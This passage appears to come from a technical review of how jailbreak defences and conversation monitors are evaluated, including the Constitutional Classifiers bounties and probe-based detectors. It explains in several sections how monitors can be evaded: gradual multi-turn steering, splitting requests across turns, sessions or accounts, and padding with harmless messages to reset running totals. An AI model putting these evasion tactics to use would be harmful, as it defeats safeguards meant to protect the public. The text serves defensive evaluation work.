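A five-turn attack gives the attacker five chances to get a harmful answer, so a fair comparison also gives single-turn attacks five queries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% for attacks of up to five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts, and attributes the difference to the attacker's gradual steering. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 = 88% of the time. That figure would be lower if some goals are harder than others, but repetition could still explain much of the gap, and the two percentages do not show how much.

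*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a better design. It gives multi-turn attacks one attempt of at most five turns, and single-turn attacks roughly the same number of queries. One of the single-turn attacks, PAIR, rewrites its prompt after each failure, up to five times, but the target model never receives the earlier attempts. Both kinds of attacker can therefore learn from the model's answers, and the main difference is whether the model receives the earlier messages. An evaluator can test the effect of the history more directly by sending the last message of each successful conversation on its own. If it works just as often, the earlier messages contributed nothing to the attack's success.

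The model's answers should also vary as they would in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a deterministic setting suppresses this variation. Repeating an identical request would then be useless, which would make the multi-turn attack look more effective by comparison.

Repetition cannot explain every multi-turn result. None of 100 single messages succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, so its true single-message ASR on such attacks was probably below 3%. Four attempts per goal could then have raised the ASR to no more than 12%, however the successes were spread over the goals. The four-message attacks reached 75.7%. The two tests used different attacks, so this comparison does not measure the effect of conversation precisely, but extra tries are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

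### Recorded conversations and live attackers

The easiest multi-turn test is to replay recorded conversations and check where the defences react. Replay is accurate for a monitor that does nothing until it stops the conversation, because such a monitor cannot affect any earlier message. Replay does not show what the attacker would do after being stopped.

Replaying a recorded attack can make a defence that changes the conversation look much stronger than it is. Suppose the fourth message in a recording asks for more detail about the third answer. If a safety instruction now makes the model refuse the third message, the fourth refers to an answer that does not exist. The model will probably ask what the user means, and the evaluator will record a failed attack. A live attacker would have reworded the third message or backtracked.

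Replaying the recorded answers along with the user's messages avoids the mismatch but can bias the results in either direction. The defended model may be more willing to give harmful help because it appears to have given some already. A monitor, however, can detect the attack more easily because the transcript contains harmful text that the defended model might never have written.

The *MT-JailBench* results suggest that attacks succeed more often when the attacker can react to the model's answers. In Crescendo and X-Teaming, the attacker writes each message after reading the model's previous answer. In the other three attacks, the attacker plans the messages in advance but can reword one that fails. With ten queries and three judges, the two reactive attacks had the highest ASRs on all four target models. The attacks differ in other ways too, but when Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's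 method of writing messages with those of the other attacks, its ASR fell substantially.

Replay is still better for comparing many versions of a monitor, because every version receives the same text. The evaluator can then run live attacks on the few versions that do well.

### What the monitor reads

To measure what conversation history contributes, an evaluator keeps the scorer the same and gives it the latest message, the last few messages, or the whole conversation so far. Other arms vary how the monitor combines scores from different turns and when it resets them. These choices can go into the same factorial design as the layers. Each arm needs its own threshold, set so that all arms have the same FPR per conversation.

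In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) compared a detector's results on the latest message with its results on the full history, using 568 attacks and 328 benign conversations. The attacks disguise words with a cipher and spread their instructions over several turns. Some benign conversations contain toxic words but have harmless goals. The detector turns text into a list of numbers and measures whether it lies closer to typical harmful or typical benign examples. They replayed only the users' messages and counted a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged any turn. For comparison, the last row gives the detector's results when each conversation was written as one complete prompt.

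| Text scored | Benign conversations flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 168 (51.2%) | 36 (6.3%) |
| All user messages so far | 72 (22.0%) | 24 (4.2%) |
| One complete prompt | 36 (11.0%) | 56 (9.9%) |

Adding history reduced both errors, which changing the threshold alone could not have done. But it may have helped mainly because Qiu and Li developed the detector on complete prompts, which several messages joined together resemble more than a single message does.

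The thresholds also came from complete prompts. A conventional classifier built on the same representation flagged 10.7% of the benign examples when they were presented as complete prompts, but it flagged every benign conversation in the replay, with or without history, so the study could not show what history would have added to that classifier. Even the detector that improved had a 22% false positive rate, which is far too high for blocking.

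*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers*, a study by researchers at the security company Zscaler, tested trained conversation detectors on a much larger scale. Its benchmark contains 5,856 jailbreak conversations and 8,182 safe ones, each 2 to 102 turns long. The study's own detector summarises each turn and compares the summaries, going back to individual words where necessary.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Safe conversations flagged |
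|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, majority of three verdicts | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Turn summaries compared with one another | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both detectors encode the turns with the same base model. The detector that compares the turns caught more attacks and flagged fewer safe conversations than the one that averages their encodings. Averaging gives every turn equal weight, so one revealing message in a long conversation has little influence.

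The four-turn window is a less useful baseline. The same Llama model did hardly any better when given the full conversation, although the researchers argue that fixed windows miss attacks that develop over a whole conversation. This suggests that something other than the window limited the baseline's performance, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of window length. Claude and Llama also weren't trained specifically for the task, while the study's own detector was trained on 98,626 conversations. Many of the safe ones came from the same public collections as those in the benchmark, although the researchers removed duplicates.

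The 92.1% figure also doesn't measure how early the detector catches an attack. The detector scores the conversation up to the last user message, and the model may already have given harmful answers by then. Some of the source datasets label attempts as jailbreaks and others label only successes, so the figure mixes detection of attempts with detection of successful attacks.

A longer window is not always better. On one model, Sheta and colleagues' detector caught more human-written attacks when it scored messages one at a time. But a short window can exclude the beginning of an attack, and the Zscaler detector keeps only the latest 24 turns. Some signals also take several turns to appear. One part of the *Stateful Guardrails* monitor checks for a decline in refusals over a default window of six turns, so it cannot reliably detect an attack that succeeds in five.

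### Adding up weak evidence

Instead of rereading the conversation, a monitor can keep a running total of the evidence. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a statistical rule for detecting that a process has changed. The total G starts at zero, and after each message the monitor calculates

G = max(0, G + evidence)

It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the message's score in an attack and its probability in a benign conversation. A score twice as common in attacks adds about 0.7, and one half as common subtracts about 0.7.

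Here is an invented run on a gradual attack and on a conversation in which a nursing student asks increasingly specific questions about painkillers:

| Message | Attack: evidence | Attack: G | Student: evidence | Student: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
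| 7 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 1.5 |

No threshold on single messages could separate the attack from the student's conversation, because the most suspicious message in either is the student's sixth. With a CUSUM threshold of 3, the monitor stops the attack at message 7 and doesn't interrupt the student. With a threshold of 2, it stops the attack at message 6 but also interrupts the student at message 7. If the attacker would have got the harmful answer at message 6, only the lower threshold prevents it.

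The floor at zero stops an attacker from using small talk to push the total below zero before the attack begins. In the example, the two harmless opening messages would otherwise delay the alarm from message 7 to message 8, and a longer opening would delay it further. But an attacker can still lower the total by sending harmless messages during the attack. After message 6, five messages with evidence of −0.5 each would bring it back to zero. If the monitor ignored negative evidence, G would never fall, and any sufficiently long conversation would trigger an alarm. An ablation should therefore test several reset rules on attacks padded with harmless messages and on long benign conversations.

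In theory, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay among rules with the same limit on false alarms, as that limit becomes very strict. This guarantee requires the evidence to average below zero in benign conversations and above zero once an attack has begun. If the scorer finds nothing suspicious in the individual messages of an attack, CUSUM has no evidence to add up. If the scorer instead rescores the whole conversation at each turn, one suspicious message raises the score at every later turn, and CUSUM counts it repeatedly.

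### A monitor that rarely raised an alarm

Pratap and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 four-message conversations, 1,000 for each of six models, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 306 | 2,220 |
| Attack did not succeed | 523 | 2,951 |

The mean ASR was 42.1%, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful attacks. It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations, which the paper treats as its false positive rate. However, the paper describes no separate benign set for this test, and an alarm during a failed attack may be correct. The 15.1% therefore does not show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users.

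The study did not test multi-turn attacks without defences, but the table puts bounds on the monitor's effect. If the monitor only stopped conversations in which it raised an alarm, it prevented at most the 523 attacks that failed after an alarm, and the ASR on the same conversations would have been between 42.1% and 50.8% without it. If it only recorded alarms, stopping those conversations would have cut the ASR from 42.1% to 37.0% at best. In either case, the monitor offered little protection against these attacks.

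Pratap and colleagues conclude that attacks split into polite, harmless-looking messages violate the assumption behind CUSUM. This is plausible, but their results do not separate the effect of the CUSUM rule from that of the scorer feeding it. A keyword scorer, which misses harmful intent expressed in other words, rated half of the conversations, and a language model rated the other half. The published figures pool the two, and the researchers call separate results the most important follow-up. Four messages also give a running total little time to build up. The original developers of this kind of monitor reported a 93% defence success rate on a different benchmark, whose subtasks were more suspicious, according to Pratap and colleagues.

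### Benign conversations that resemble attacks

A conversation monitor can do well in a test by learning a pattern unrelated to harm. In CoSafe, a public dataset of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every other conversation has one. *Stateful Guardrails* shows that counting the messages separates the two groups perfectly. A detector that combined topic drift, disclosed information and declining refusals had an AUC of 0.9999 there, but its AUC fell to 0.083 when the same attacks were compared with ordinary three-message conversations. The ordinary conversations nearly always scored higher because their users moved between topics more.

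Researchers generated attacks and benign "twins" with eight user messages each and similar topics. In one group, the two sets still differed unintentionally because the benign twins discussed famous historical figures while the attacks targeted fictional people. The detector counted more names in the benign conversations and ranked them as more dangerous. A useful check is to run deliberately crude detectors, such as a message count or a name count, and replace the benign twins if any of these detectors does much better than chance.

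Benign controls should also escalate. People learning a subject move from broad questions to more technical ones, and a monitor that treats growing detail as a sign of attack will interrupt them. The Zscaler benchmark includes synthetic conversations of this kind. Matched controls are harder for detectors than everyday traffic. At the same threshold, one detector in *Stateful Guardrails* flagged 17.5% of the matched controls but none of about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations.

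Another of its detectors shows how much calibration data can matter. The researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, first with the original wording and then with paraphrased versions. According to the paper's text, switching to the paraphrased attacks raised the share of ShareGPT conversations flagged from 11.6% to 20.0%. One of its tables gives zero instead of 11.6%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Calibrating on a third set of synthetic conversations produced the 80% rate mentioned earlier.

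Calibration can also fail in the other direction. The researchers tested a detector trained on the paraphrased conversations on 750 human-written attacks and 222 benign conversations, all with three user messages. Its AUC was 0.919, which suggests that it was good at ranking attacks above benign conversations. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, however, it detected only 20.7% of the attacks, with an FPR of 1.8%, which is much less protection than a developer would expect from the AUC.

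### Parts that pass when checked alone

A split-up request tests what a conversation monitor adds only if the message classifier would have let every part through. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 split-up attacks, but the classifier flagged at least one part in 70 of the 100. If the monitor's 90 catches include all 70 of those, it caught only 20 of the 30 attacks that the classifier missed, or 67%.

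*BioFirewall* screens genome-editing plans produced by AI agents. Its session monitor combines related requests and checks whether together they form a plan that the system would have refused or sent for review if submitted whole. The developers built 60 attacks that divide a large rearrangement into small edits and another 60 that divide a piece of DNA into fragments, and the monitor caught all 120. The developers left a third type of attack out of this total because the ordinary checks already flagged its individual parts.

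The monitor worked as designed and caught all 120 attacks, so its true detection rate on such attacks is probably above 97%. But the developers built both types of attack to exercise the monitor's two methods of combining requests, so the test does not cover an attacker looking for a third way to split a plan. In matched benign sessions, the main run had no false alarms, while other random versions produced one in 60 for the fragment test. The developers describe the experiment as a functional check, not a measure of robustness to split-up attacks in general.

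By the same standard, Qiu and Li's replay provides little evidence about hidden intent. Scoring each message alone flagged 532 of the 568 attacks, so at most 36 could show what the history added to detection. A stronger test would set the message classifier to an acceptable FPR, keep only the attacks that got past it, and compare the two versions of the detector on those attacks.

### Attacks across sessions and accounts

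Most conversation monitors reset to zero when the user opens a new chat. In the CUSUM example, an attacker who sent messages 1 to 5 in one conversation and the rest in another would finish with totals of 1.8 and 2.3, both below the threshold of 3. A monitor that kept a single total for the whole account would still raise the alarm at message 7.

Gradual attacks often rely on the model's earlier answers, which are missing when the attacker continues in a new conversation. Pasting them in gives the classifiers more to detect. Splitting works better when the attacker can divide the task into independent questions and combine the answers elsewhere. The judge then has to read the collected answers together. Each may look harmless alone, so a judge that reads them separately could report an ASR of zero.

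An evaluator can test this by sending the same set of questions in one conversation, in several conversations on one account, and from several accounts. A fall in detection between the first two conditions shows how much the monitor depends on having all the questions in one conversation. A further fall in the third shows how much the account-level checks depend on having the requests on one account. BioFirewall's test covers only requests within a session. OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations, and evaluating such a system requires accounts with realistic histories rather than a set of unrelated transcripts.

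The benign test data needs the same histories, because a total that carries over between conversations can eventually flag an innocent specialist. The nursing student ends the first conversation at 1.5. If the student has two more identical conversations and the total never resets, G passes 3 at the sixth message of the third. Letting the total fade over time would reduce such errors, but it would also let a patient attacker wait for it to fall. When the total carries over, the FPR per user matters more than the FPR per conversation. Linking accounts adds another source of error, since people at one hospital or university may share a network and ask about the same sensitive subjects.

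## Human red-teaming and live traffic: the Constitutional Classifiers studies

Red-teamers working for a bounty can freely mix single messages, long conversations and automated tools. In Anthropic's two studies of Constitutional Classifiers, they look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic also runs the defence on real traffic and counts refusals. The red-teaming results and refusal counts describe a trade-off only if they come from the same system at the same thresholds.

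A Constitutional Classifier is a language model fine-tuned to enforce a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Another model writes the training examples from that list, so the developer can cover a new danger by changing the list. Most of the tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make such a weapon. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. An attacker can improve those odds by retrying or by using different jailbreaks for different steps, so stopping universal jailbreaks makes the task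 harder but not impossible.

### Three versions in the 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues report on three versions of the defence, and it is easy to credit one version with another's results.

| Version | Test against attacks | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, CBRN | About 4,720 hours of human attacks, no universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Improved classifiers, CBRN | Replay of prompts written against the prototype | About 1.74% |
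| Improved classifiers, chemical weapons only | Automated attacks, ASR cut from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

For the prototype, the researchers invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on the task (90% interval). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, although nine answered more than six. One report seemed to succeed, but the researchers excluded it after finding that a deployment fault had delivered text the output classifier had already flagged. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

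The human red-teaming therefore tested a system that refused almost half of all traffic, too much for a commercial product. The version with an acceptable refusal rate faced only automated attacks. Some of these were designed to get around classifiers, but none adapted to this system's replies. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic reports on its web page about the study (2025) that it was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

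Sharma and colleagues ran a small ablation on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The ASR was about 16% on a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that beat the refusal training, and the output classifier missed about a quarter of the rest. Many of the prompts failed even on the model with no safeguards, because the red-teamers wrote them to beat the complete system and often changed the meaning of the question to get it through. The 14% is therefore much too low as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve against refusal training alone. The automated attacks, which were filtered to keep only prompts that worked on an unprotected model, succeeded against it 86% of the time.

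In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system that guarded against eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. No participant got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. Participants received feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal service it could have responded to the attacks.

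### Four systems in the 2026 study

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with human red-teaming and reported each one's refusals on live traffic. The last-generation system has an input classifier and an output classifier that reads the response alone. The second system replaces both with one exchange classifier. The third is a cascade of a small exchange classifier and a larger one. The fourth, the production system, replaces the cascade's small classifier with an activation probe.

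Red-teamers had to develop one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. Language models first produced responses without safeguards and turned the important details into a grading rubric for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the points that the unguarded model earned. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions, and the discovery rate is the number of such attacks divided by the number of red-teaming queries.

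| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Refusals on traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
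| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The intervals are not in the study. They treat the finds as a Poisson process, meaning that each query has the same tiny chance of producing one, independently of the others. For k finds in Q million queries, the exact 95% limits are

lower = χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2Q, upper = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2Q

where χ²(p; d) is the point below which a share p of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom lies.

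All four intervals overlap widely. The production system's measured rate is about a quarter of the last-generation system's, but it rests on one find. Even at the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about 3.7 finds on average. If the two systems were equally robust, each of their 14 combined finds would have had a 22% chance of falling to the production system, because it received 22% of their combined queries. The chance that it would get at most one is

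0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 = 0.15

This one-sided p-value is too high to establish an improvement. The same calculation gives about 0.25 for the exchange classifier compared with the previous generation, and 0.11 for the two-stage cascade. In its summary of the study, Anthropic (2026) credits the exchange classifier with cutting successful attempts by more than half. The measured rate did fall by that much, but with two finds the true change could be much larger or zero.

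Pooling the three newer systems gives slightly stronger evidence. They had eight finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation (one-sided p = 0.045). The newer designs as a group are therefore fairly likely to be harder to break, although nobody planned this comparison in advance and a two-sided test doubles the p-value. If the true rates were 18.7 and 5.1 per million, an evaluator would need roughly 900,000 queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test.

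These intervals understate the uncertainty because successful attacks are not independent. A red-teamer who has found one can often produce several variants of it.

### What changed between the campaigns

The four campaigns also differed in ways that could have changed the discovery rate without any change in the classifiers.

Before testing the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions. Some questions are much harder to jailbreak than others. In the 2025 bounty, the hardest question was jailbroken in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability only if it succeeds on at least six questions, so two or three harder questions could disqualify most of the attacks that would otherwise count.

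Red-teamers also received the old questions and rubrics to practise on, which should have helped them find more successful attacks. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, but attacks that worked on fewer questions earned less than before. Someone with an attack that worked on six questions may therefore have kept improving it instead of submitting it.

The denominator changed as well. Queries used up API credits in the earlier campaigns but were free in the later ones. People probably send more queries per idea when queries are free, which lowers the number of finds per thousand queries even if the system is no harder to break. The count also includes only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, a filter meant to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier puts more users over that threshold, which increases the denominator.

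The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the 2025 study found that the classifiers provided most of the protection. That is a reasonable argument about refusal training, but a model's ability also affects how well an attack succeeds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that disguise the exchange. A model that loses less of its ability under the same disguise could earn half the rubric's points where a weaker one would not.

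The exchange classifier and the last-generation system come closest to a matched comparison. The researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both campaigns used the earlier bounty rules. However, the two systems guarded different models, and one of them has only two finds.

### Time to discovery

Cunningham and colleagues also report how long each attack took to develop, mostly from the red-teamers' own estimates. Four of the 13 attacks on the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to develop. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. The five attacks on the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only attack on the production system took 30.

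The study points out that the production system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, is the longest of the four systems. However, a minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the shortest of 13 would average 2.3 hours, while a single find would average 30. The production system's minimum could be the longest only because it had the fewest finds. By average time, it did slightly worse than the two-stage cascade, though a single find is a poor basis for either ranking.

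Average discovery times also leave out everyone who tried and failed. A system that one person breaks in 30 hours while 100 others fail is much stronger than one that everybody breaks in 30 hours, yet both have the same average. An evaluator can include the failures with survival analysis, which doctors use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. If a red-teamer stops after 40 hours without success, the method counts that person's discovery time as longer than 40 hours.

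### Hours without a universal jailbreak

In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, no one got the production system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. If universal jailbreaks occurred at a constant rate, the rule of three would put that rate below 3/1,736 per hour, or about one every 579 hours, with 95% confidence.

The rate is unlikely to be constant, because people learn how a defence behaves and prizes attract more effort. In the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. Participants went five days without clearing all eight levels, and then four did so within two days. An estimate of the risk made on the fifth day would have been far too low for the sixth.

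A large total of hours can also mean little time per person. The 4,720 hours in the 2025 bounty average about 26 per active participant, whereas the universal jailbreak on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A thousand people who each try for an hour will find the easy attacks repeatedly and may never find the difficult ones.

The two-stage cascade shows that a bounty campaign can miss universal jailbreaks. Its campaign ran to 569,000 queries without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the bounty did find them, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system had a third as many bounty queries. The absence of a universal jailbreak among them is good evidence that participants of similar skill, under similar rules, will rarely find one in a comparable amount of time, but it places no useful limit on what a well-equipped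 expert could do.

The result also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production system must have answered six or seven of the eight questions, because the high-risk category required more than five and nobody reached eight. This attack may well meet the study's general definition of a universal jailbreak, which is one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain, but the headline result requires all eight. Two attacks that each answered a different four questions would together give an attacker all eight answers, yet neither would count as a high-risk vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues had checked for this in 2025 by combining each person's reports. Under their stricter standard, which required answers to match an unguarded model's detail, the best red-teamer reached six of ten questions.

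Rubric grading can count too many successes as well as too few. In the 2025 bounty, the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with answers that earned points by being very long. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. In the demonstration, by contrast, the grader sometimes refused to grade, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. That error rate is negligible for an ordinary test, but it could matter when a whole comparison depends on a single discovery.

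### Probe and classifier together

The production design came from ablations on recorded attacks. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers, and set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. At that setting, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed the smaller of the cascade's two classifiers and nearly matched the larger one.

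The researchers then varied the probe one part at a time. A probe that used all the model's layers had an ASR of about 1.4%, and using fewer layers raised it. Two changes to the training each helped, and they worked best together. One averages the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, and the other gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. Without that weighting, training would penalise the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless whenever the exchange later became harmful.

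Combining the probe with the larger classifier produced the lowest ASR of any pair, well below either alone. Combining the two classifiers helped only a little. This agrees with the Spearman rank correlations between their scores, which measure how similarly two classifiers rank the same jailbreak attempts. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two classifiers, even though the probe learned from the same kind of data, with labels produced by another Constitutional Classifier.

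The fall in ASR at the same WildChat refusal rate is stronger evidence that the two layers work well together than their low rank correlation. A low correlation is not enough, because a classifier that assigned scores at random would also be uncorrelated with any other. Such a classifier would add no protection, so it could not have produced the fall in ASR. The correlation also covers all attempts, including those that both layers catch easily, while the joint miss rate depends on the few attempts that score low on both.

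The reported gain is probably a little too large. The researchers chose the weights for each pair to minimise ASR on the same exchanges they used to report it. This choice alone cannot explain much of the improvement, because each pair had only one weight to choose and equal weighting did almost as well. They also compared loss functions and numbers of layers on recorded attacks, which gave the design more chances to fit that data. The human red-teaming of the production system avoided this problem because it used new attacks, but it produced only one find, which is too few to measure what the probe contributed.

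The test on recorded attacks counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared. The researchers note that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

### Refusals on live traffic

The probe also greatly reduced the compute needed to run the system. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the last-generation system. The two-stage cascade cut that compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself, so the cascade and other changes contributed a factor of about 1.8. Replacing the first classifier with a probe cut compute by a further factor of eight. According to Anthropic's summary, the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

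The production system refused 0.050% of traffic, about 39% more than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%, so some of its advantage in discovery rate, if that advantage is real, could have come from stricter blocking. The version of the abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference page calls the two-stage cascade "production-grade" and gives its 0.036% rate, so readers may see either figure described that way.

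Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The baseline for that comparison is the 0.38-point increase measured on 5,000 conversations in 2025, which was not statistically significant. The drop is 32% against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own last-generation system. The summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it covers all traffic, so it is better read as an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate.

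These rates were measured over different periods and in different ways. The chart comparing the four systems uses refusals from the first week after deployment. The production figure comes from the month of shadow deployment in December 2025, when the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

Shadow deployment also has drawbacks, because it can undercount or overcount refusals. A user who meets a real refusal may rephrase the question several times and cause more refusals, which a shadow test cannot capture. An evaluator can measure this undercount by turning on blocking for a small random share of users. Overcounting can occur because a conversation that would have stopped at its first refusal continues and may trigger several more flags. Counting only the first flag in each conversation reduces this error.

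Calibration on WildChat was also only a rough guide to refusal rates on live traffic. The exchange classifier and the last-generation system both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic they refused 0.038% and 0.073%, almost a factor of two apart. Differences in the models served and the time period may explain some of the gap. WildChat is a useful common starting point for researchers, but a developer comparing two candidates should run both in shadow mode on the same traffic and use the results to adjust their thresholds.

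### Later tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has been more successful at breaking defences than Anthropic's bounty participants. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. For biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to break one system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two systems, and the institute found much weaker protection for other models and subjects. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours may therefore become a less useful measure, since one person can leave such a tool running.

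A test by the research organisation FAR.AI also found no universal attacks against two of its target models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 1,500 attacks from publicly known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains. The random attacks alone included 63 that worked on Grok 4.5 and 18 that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are large enough to rank Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above the other two models with confidence.

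The zeros are weaker evidence about how secure the two best models are. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of attacks that work could still be as high as 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations might be universal jailbreaks. The researchers also did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model with this method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists, and warns that finding none does not certify a model as secure.

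The automated judge's errors made the test even stricter. On 600 responses labelled by people, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, even an attack that always worked would have an average measured rate of 67%. However, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, so the judge presumably misses fewer of the answers that the strongest attacks produce, though near-universal attacks could still have gone uncounted.

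Google DeepMind has tested a probe combined with a language model on a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set their probes' thresholds on prompts from different sources than the test prompts, which guards against the kind of tuning in Anthropic's ablation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars were wide, but the result supports Anthropic's finding that the two kinds of classifier complement each other.

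The same tests show how much a refusal rate depends on the traffic. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of benign security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Kramár and colleagues used these findings in the defences now running on Gemini. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

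OpenAI also pays people to look for universal jailbreaks, under different rules. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), a single prompt had to get the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat. That is harder than developing a strategy and adjusting it to each question, so the same number of hours without a successful jailbreak would be weaker evidence of security. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that the company has since made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. If higher rewards attract more skilled attackers, they could find more jailbreaks even as the defences improve, so comparing years would require data on the rewards, the participants' experience and the hours each spent.

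## Weighing missed attacks against blocked users

Anthropic's production classifiers refused slightly more traffic than the earlier two-stage cascade, and they may also have been harder to break. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many blocked conversations are worth accepting to prevent one successful attack. Experiments can't determine that number, but they can show which decisions depend on it.

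### Curves and dominated systems

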